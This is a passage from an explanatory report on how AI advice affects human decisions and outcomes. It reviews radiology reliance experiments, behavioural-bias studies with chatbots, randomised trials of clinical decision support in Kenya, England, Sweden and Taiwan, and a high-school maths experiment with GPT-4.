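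The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident, usually correctly, that a condition was absent.

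To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates beliefs perfectly. In their model,

log(odds after advice) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before advice).

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what the reasoner already knows. The radiologists' *d* was close to 1, but their *b* was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image.

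Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. The odds go from 0.25 to 1, a factor of four. If the AI also predicts 50% because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing and should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats this prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the AI only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by two and arrives at 67%. Seeing the prediction has made this radiologist's estimate worse, even though they gave the AI too little weight.

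Simply urging doctors to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because it would correct one mistake but worsen the other. Agarwal and colleagues did not test training that addresses both. The radiologists saw 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and about 60% had already used AI tools, but months of use with feedback might teach them more. The researchers also caution that the result may not apply to generative AI. A chatbot can explain its reasoning, which might help a doctor notice that they and the chatbot are relying on the same shadow.

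### Results across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

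Combinations of people and AI lost performance on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic of reliance, because people who know more than the AI are more likely to notice when it is wrong.

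The better of the person or the AI alone is a demanding standard, because a combination can fall short of it and still improve on the unaided person. That improvement may be what a hospital or a patient cares about. The experiments are also old for the field, and few can have involved chatbots like those people use now.

### Everyday decisions

Members of the public usually have less knowledge to check the advice against. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, gave four decision problems to 3,793 adults in the UK and US. Each problem tested a known bias by varying a detail that should not affect the answer. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Some had already paid the full $300, which they could not get back, and others had paid only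 a $30 deposit. Those who had paid more were more likely to keep the hotel room.

One group had no LLM, and a second could click to consult one based on Google's Gemini Flash. According to the report's methods section, the third group, "Shown LLM", had to send the LLM at least one message before answering, but according to the summary, the advice appeared by default.

| Irrelevant detail | Effect without an LLM | Effect in the "Shown LLM" group |
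|---|---|---|
| Having already paid for the worse room | 29 points more keep it | 16 points more |
| Bad luck on the better of two taxi routes | 32 points more switch to the worse one | 10 points more |
| A random number of 50,000 instead of 100 before guessing daily US births | Median guess rises by 24,000 | Rises by 2,000 |
| A pointless third option among magazine subscriptions | About 10 points fewer choose the cheap one | About 30 points fewer |

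The LLM reduced three of the biases and increased the fourth. With the magazine subscriptions, it could point out that the pointless option was there to make the expensive one look good, yet still recommend the expensive one as the logical choice. Participants seem to have followed good and bad advice alike. Another group used a version that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers, which did not significantly reduce any of the first three biases. People who had used an LLM did no better on two similar problems afterwards without it.

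These results are less reliable than the sample size suggests. The choices were hypothetical, and dropout rates differed widely between groups. Of the people without an LLM, 94% finished, compared with 70% in the "Shown LLM" group and 65% in the reflective group. The people who dropped out also differed from those who finished. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions, some effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

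The BIT problems did not give people the option of declining to answer. That option matters in medicine because a person who admits to not knowing what is wrong may ask a doctor. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The table gives the share of questions on which participants said they didn't know or gave no real answer.

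| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice appears automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% reported in the press comes from experiment 1b, which had 310 participants. In later experiments, with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

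Small financial stakes helped a little. In experiment 3, when participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%. They were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI.

This is strong evidence of over-reliance, but only for questions like the hairstyle of a minor film character, where most people have no firm opinion and no particular reason to doubt a confident answer. The experiment also can't measure under-reliance, because the advice was nearly always wrong. With a reliable AI, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that case, though they report that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the same questions correctly.

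Other research on advice points in the opposite direction. A review that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two recent experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers and made less use of the advice than they could have. Like the radiologists, these participants had their own judgement to weigh against the advice. An evaluator therefore can't assume that users trust AI too much, or too little, without measuring both rates for the users and task in question.

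### What a study of decisions needs

A tier 4 study, like a tier 3 study, needs a randomly chosen group that decides without the AI. Recording users' answers before they see the advice also helps, but it cannot replace this group, because users can improve a decision just by considering it a second time.

The study also needs enough cases in which the AI is wrong, which is difficult with an accurate system. If 50 doctors assess five cases each and the AI is right 95% of the time, only about 12 of the 250 decisions involve wrong advice. If the doctors follow it in six of those 12, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anything from 25% to 75%. Researchers can plant errors to get a better estimate, as long as they weight the results by how often the AI is wrong in ordinary use. But if they plant too many, users who keep noticing mistakes will become more suspicious than they would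 be in practice. The scoring also has to count harmful decisions against the user, which the scoring in the management trial did not do.

Experiments should use real stakes where possible. Researchers can't ethically give patients advice they know is dangerous, so experiments with planted errors will mostly have to use invented or past cases. Bonuses for accuracy are a partial substitute for real stakes. They changed behaviour in the film experiments but made no significant difference to the radiologists, who may have been taking care already. To study decisions with real consequences, researchers can log how clinicians respond to alerts, as a study in Kenya did, or ask people later whether they followed the personal advice they received.

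### Whether AI alone is the right comparator

If an AI does better alone than with a doctor, one could argue that it should work without the doctor, and that a trial comparing doctors with and without AI sets too low a standard. The pair can do better than the unaided doctor and still do much worse than the AI alone. On this view, every trial should also test the AI alone.

The evidence for the premise is mixed. GPT-4 alone was well ahead in the diagnosis trial, but it scored about the same as doctors with GPT-4 in the management trial, where the confidence interval for the difference ran from −7 to 9 points. In the trial of the structured workflow, the AI alone had a small lead that could have been due to chance. In all three trials, the AI was given cases that clinicians had already written up, selecting the relevant findings. Because the AI did not have to interview or examine anyone,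 Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that an LLM should diagnose patients without a doctor.

In the radiology experiment, which started from images instead of summaries, the better choice depended on the case. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its predictions, but radiologists did better when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated how best to divide the work, using shadows in the lungs as their main example and assuming that a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that the cardiologist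 Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar have recommended dividing the work between radiologists and AI. Rajpurkar worked on the radiology experiment, so this is not an independent endorsement.

The right comparator depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. A hospital considering whether to let software clear normal X-rays should compare the software alone with its current practice, and include radiologists assisted by the software as a third group. When someone has a headache at home, only they can decide to go to hospital, so AI alone is not an option. The AI's own score is still useful there for measuring how much is lost between its advice and the person's decision, as in the Oxford trial.

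A hospital also cannot use separate scores for the AI and the radiologists to infer the results of dividing cases between them. Radiologists who know that the software has already removed the easy cases may expect more disease in the rest and read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

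## From better decisions to better health

Better decisions do not necessarily make people healthier. A patient may recover whatever the doctor does, the treatment may not work, or the next appointment may be weeks away. When the user is a clinician, the outcome that matters at tier 5 is the patient's. To measure it, researchers have to follow real patients after real consultations, and they need many patients because serious outcomes are often rare.

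### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years and then intern for one. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool built into its electronic record system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool sends the notes so far to the model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow means advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but doesn't have to follow. With the previous version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and did so in only about 60% of visits.

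Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

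These are process measures, which assess how well clinicians did the task. The raters saw only the written record, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where note length probably matters most. Two raters who judged the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so this should not have favoured either group. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

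The benefit depended on how Penda managed the tool. AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with access were ignoring or missing most of the warnings. Penda then coached them, appointed an enthusiast in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from the period with coaching. In the first month, the reduction was only 4%, which could have been chance.

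Penda also phones patients eight days after a visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' own reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when raters judged that they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when raters judged all their medicines appropriate (12.3%). Some patients may have wanted a drug they didn't need and been satisfied once they got it.

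Two deaths during the study show how a correct warning can fail to help. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult and so could not see the several red alerts it had issued about checking the heart and lungs more closely. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. This clinician did have access, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen early in the first month, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the recommendation. If the clinician did not see it, a failure at tier 1 prevented the use of advice that might have saved the infant's life.

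### The randomised trial of treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began four days after that study ended and tested an almost identical tool in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which group the patient was in.

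| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rating of the diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36), better with AI |
| Panel's rating of the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34), better with AI |
| Correct decision on antibiotics for fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Started treatment after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
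| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Experts again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific actions, such as prescribing antibiotics for a fever. Either the tool improved the notes more than the care, or the groups of patients checked for each action were too small to show a difference. For example, only 315 patients had a fever high enough to count.

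### Why the odds ratio points the other way

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and with only about six clinicians per clinic, some clinics had far more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

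If failure was more common in the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the overall percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3%) | 40 in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

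Here the AI lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the AI group has a higher rate overall because three-quarters of its patients attended the riskier clinic. The trial's main analysis avoided this problem by comparing patients within clinics, and it also allowed for differences between clinicians, so the adjusted figure is the better one to use. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, although the estimates for single clinics are very uncertain.

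The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this means five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The main interval just excludes an effect that large, but the intervals in two of their other analyses extended to 50% lower odds, so a halving is not quite ruled out. A large increase in failures is unlikely. The result can fairly be described as "no significant difference" but not as "no effect". The trial could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter, which would be worthwhile in a network with 400,000 visits a year.

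The trial provides even less information about the most serious events. Only 31 patients died or went into hospital, so the interval runs from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. Simulations by two outside academics suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. The team describes AI Consult as safe because independent reviewers attributed none of these events to it, but warns that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

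### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

To find out where benefit might have been lost, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued a red alert. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

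Clinicians fully followed 195 pieces of advice. Even if all 195 were good, they did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 good ones, or 79%. This looks like under-reliance on a large scale. But partial adherence may still have dealt with the most dangerous problem in a case, and the alerts sometimes didn't account for the circumstances. In the earlier study, one clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

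The trial's protocol added no incentives to use the tool, because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure its effect in routine care. In the earlier study, coaching had roughly halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. A trial with the same coaching might have found a larger effect, but it would have tested the coaching together with the tool.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool, which would make the difference between the groups smaller. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could learn from each other. Some in the control group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier study, in which clinicians gradually learned to avoid mistakes that would have triggered an alert.

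### Errors that never reach the patient

Under-reliance is probably not the whole explanation, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. Judging by the figures from the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, while about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The two studies used different standards, but the gap is so large that most of these errors can't have led to a failure within two weeks. A tool could therefore remove many of them and barely change the failure rate.

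Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, similarly says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions pass without much treatment, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency care on arrival, some of whom might have had the most to gain. Penda's care was already good by local standards. An earlier reminder system that didn't use AI, along with other improvements, had raised its adherence to guidelines from the national level of about 40% to over 90%.

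A trial that measures failure within two weeks also misses some benefits. Controlling high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and avoiding an unnecessary antibiotic mainly helps other people, by slowing the spread of resistance.

### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, found a different kind of obstacle. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested. Software called qXR checked each one for signs of disease. On randomly chosen days, it alerted radiology staff to the abnormal ones so that staff could report on those first. Staff could see the software's findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order of reporting.

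| Median time from chest X-ray | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The 13-hour gain in reporting time was statistically significant, but none of the later differences were, and neither was the difference in cancer stage at diagnosis. The median of 53 days to a CT scan is longer than the time to a cancer diagnosis because it includes every later scan, many of them done for unrelated reasons. The researchers counted them all in case a normal AI result led doctors to delay a scan the patient needed. Their analysis of scans within 14 days is more relevant to suspected cancer, and it also showed no difference.

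The result is less surprising given that the thirteen hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days that a diagnosis took without prioritisation. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten days. A gain that large was possible only if an earlier report also sped up the steps that followed.

Those steps take up the time. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, lists them: someone has to tell the patient, book the CT scan, find a clinic appointment and put the case before a meeting of specialists. Under English guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a scan within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day. Getting the X-ray report on Tuesday evening instead of Wednesday morning makes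 no difference if the first free scanner appointment is the following week.

*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial, without AI, of 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital. In some sessions, radiographers reported on the X-ray before the patient left and offered a same-day CT scan if they suspected cancer. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in these sessions and 63 days in the others. Standard reporting at this hospital already took a median of one hour, so immediate reporting made the reports only about an hour faster. The rest of the month saved must have come mainly from having the patient still in the building and a scanner available. The estimate is uncertain because the trial included only 49 patients with lung cancer.

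Some English and Scottish hospitals have introduced AI and reorganised the pathway at the same time. One reported that the time from X-ray to CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6, but nobody can tell how much of that gain came from the AI. LungIMPACT kept the pathway the same, so it can't show what prioritisation would achieve in a hospital that was ready to act on it. It also can't show whether having the software is better than not having it.

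One result from the trial deserves more study. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged an abnormality but the radiology report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the report showed an abnormality. Some of these patients might have been diagnosed earlier if staff had followed the software. But it also raised many false alarms, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases where the person writing the report clearly made a mistake.

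LungIMPACT also shows that early results can mislead. According to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, Woznitza reported that in interim results, the median time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared in the full data.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial had better results, partly because a system for acting on the AI's output already existed. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram and invite women with suspicious findings back for further tests. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Follow-up was the same as in standard screening.

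| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and still found 29% more cancers. But finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's primary endpoint was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. These include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible. Interval cancers account for about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be more aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI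 in population-based breast cancer screening*, the report of another Swedish trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion.

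Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases among almost 106,000 women could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that the AI caused the difference.

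The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Researchers calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total number of screening and interval cancers. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 64 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, in which case the AI found them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one, but it exposes the woman to unnecessary treatment.

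Interval cancers are also a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because they assume it predicts that outcome. The assumption has more support than usual here, because randomised trials have shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of harmless cancers). The same review describes a similar gap in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients with AI and 40% without it. Most of the gain came from small growths, and the researchers didn't measure how many patients later developed cancer.

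MASAI's strongest result may be the saving in radiologists' time. If a new method cuts the work by almost half, it is worth adopting even if women are merely no worse off, and the trial provides fairly good evidence of that. AI Consult lengthened consultations in the 2025 study from a median of 13 minutes to 16, so it needed to improve care to justify its use. (In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.)

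### Electrocardiograms in Taiwan

Very few trials of medical AI have measured whether patients live longer. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, reviewed 88 published randomised trials and found none with mortality as the primary endpoint. He was writing about a new trial that did have this endpoint, which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. The trial tested an AI model that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that hospitals routinely make on admission. It included 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. The researchers randomly chose the patients for whom the physician received the AI's report, which carried a warning if the risk was high.

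*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, includes only one randomised trial that showed a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. In that trial, physicians received warnings only about patients whose ECG the AI had classed as high-risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Most of the benefit was among the high-risk patients (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), as one would expect if the warnings caused the improvement.

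High-risk patients in the AI group received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, but the researchers have not established how this care saved lives (PH-KSP's *A large-scale RCT study in Taiwan*). Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, an effect so large that later trials will probably find a smaller one. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the system (*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*).

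The trial's estimate could also be biased because the same physicians treated patients in both groups. If intensive care beds or staff were scarce, patients with a warning may have received care that would otherwise have gone to equally sick patients without one. The trial would then overstate the benefit of using the AI for every patient. But physicians may also have learned from the warnings to recognise high-risk patients in the control group, which would make the benefit look smaller. Assigning whole wards or hospitals at random would reduce both problems.

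Two other trials of ECG alerts had different results. In one, with 43,234 patients, the AI looked for a type of heart attack in which a blocked artery has to be reopened as fast as possible. Emergency patients in the AI group had the artery reopened a median of 82 minutes after arrival, compared with 96 in the control group. Physicians knew what to do after an alert, and the hospital was organised to do it quickly.

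In the other trial, physicians made more diagnoses, but no fewer patients died. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes an AI that looks for signs that a hospital patient's heart is pumping too little blood with each beat. Physicians would normally confirm the problem with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Within 30 days, about 1.5% of patients in the AI group had a new diagnosis of weak pumping, compared with 1.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Physicians did not order more scans, even for patients whom the AI had classed as high-risk. Overall, 17.1% of the AI group and 17.3% of the control group had one. Death rates were also about the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%. The alerts seem to have helped physicians find the problem, but four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients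 could hardly have changed the death rate noticeably within a month.

### What the successful trials have in common

| Trial | Room for improvement | What happened after the AI's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Small: about 2% of patients had a treatment failure | Clinicians often followed the advice only in part | No clear change in failures |
| LungIMPACT, England | Large: 46 days to a cancer diagnosis | Faster reports, then the usual wait for scans and clinics | No faster diagnosis |
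| MASAI, Sweden | Moderate: standard screening missed about a quarter of cancers | Radiologists recalled women through the existing programme | More cancers found, interval cancers no worse |
| ECG mortality alerts, Taiwan | Moderate: 4.3% of patients died within 90 days | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Fewer deaths |
| ECG heart attack alerts, Taiwan | Moderate: 96 minutes to the procedure | Emergency procedure, already available | 14 minutes faster |
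| ECG alerts for weak pumping | Moderate: 4.5% of patients died within 30 days | No increase in heart scans | More new diagnoses, no clear change in deaths |

An AI system can improve outcomes only if enough patients would do badly without it. This condition was hardest to meet in the Kenyan clinics, where 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. Before a trial, evaluators can look up how often the bad outcome occurs and how many cases better care could have prevented. The second figure matters more, because a hospital ward may have a high death rate from illnesses that nobody can cure, and even perfect predictions won't lower that rate.

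The treatment also has to work, and work better if it starts earlier or is given to different patients. Opening a blocked artery during a heart attack meets this condition, but the CA125 trial showed that earlier chemotherapy for relapsed ovarian cancer did not. Patients with many of the minor infections seen in primary care may recover whether they get the right treatment or the wrong one.

Finally, hospitals have to be able to deliver the treatment in time. In MASAI and the heart attack trial, they already had staff, appointments and procedures for patients with a positive result. In LungIMPACT they had too few, so earlier reports mostly meant that patients started waiting for follow-up sooner. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that an AI finding should prompt an immediate review by a person and, if that person agrees, a set of further tests. A hospital could test which change matters by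 randomly assigning patients to AI prioritisation, a guaranteed same-day scan, both or neither.

This explanation broadly fits the six trials, but it is easy to find a pattern in six results after seeing them. The trials also differ in ways unrelated to these conditions. The AI in the three successful trials looked for a specific finding or risk in an image or a heart trace, while AI Consult had to comment on almost any complaint. AI Consult was the only one of the six to use a language model, so the successes are weak evidence that chatbots or general assistants will improve patients' health. The endpoints also differ, and LungIMPACT would have counted as a success if its primary endpoint had been the time to the X-ray report.

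Agweyu and colleagues wonder what the right endpoint is for a general tool in primary care. Measures specific to one disease capture too little of what such a tool does, and deaths are so rare that few trials could be large enough to detect a difference. Process measures may reasonably be enough when they track the treatment patients receive and earlier trials have already shown that the treatment works. If a tool leads more people with high blood pressure to start effective drugs, researchers shouldn't have to wait years to count the strokes it prevents. This reasoning doesn't extend to experts' opinions of the notes. In the Kenyan trial, experts rated treatment plans higher with AI Consult, but among patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23 of 132 in that group started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 in the control group.

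## Outcomes in learning, work and personal life

People also consult AI systems about homework, software and their relationships. The six tiers apply to these uses too, once evaluators decide what counts as a right answer and a better outcome.

| Field | Answer accuracy (tier 2) | User's outcome (tier 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of exercises the model solves correctly | What the student can do later without the model |
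| Work | Share of programming tasks the model completes alone | Time saved, software released, income or profit |
| Personal advice | Share of replies that experts consider safe and appropriate | Well-being weeks later |
| Risk assessment | Score on questions about dangerous subjects | Harm that the user could not have caused without the model |

How well people perform while using the tool is a process measure, like the experts' ratings of treatment plans in the Kenyan trial, but it is easy to mistake for an outcome. For example, a student who uses a chatbot can hand in better homework but learn less from doing it.

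### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured the two separately in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on assigned problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

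Students could use AI only during practice, and their resources varied by class. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The scores below, out of 100, come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are adjusted for students' previous grades.

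| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI if the class had it | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI.

Bastani and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that students used GPT Base as a crutch, not that it taught them the wrong methods, since the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes seem to have affected practice much more than learning. In practice, its users scored an estimated 36 points higher than students without AI on problems it always solved,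 and about 9 points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. The effect on the matching exam problems did not differ significantly between these two groups of problems.

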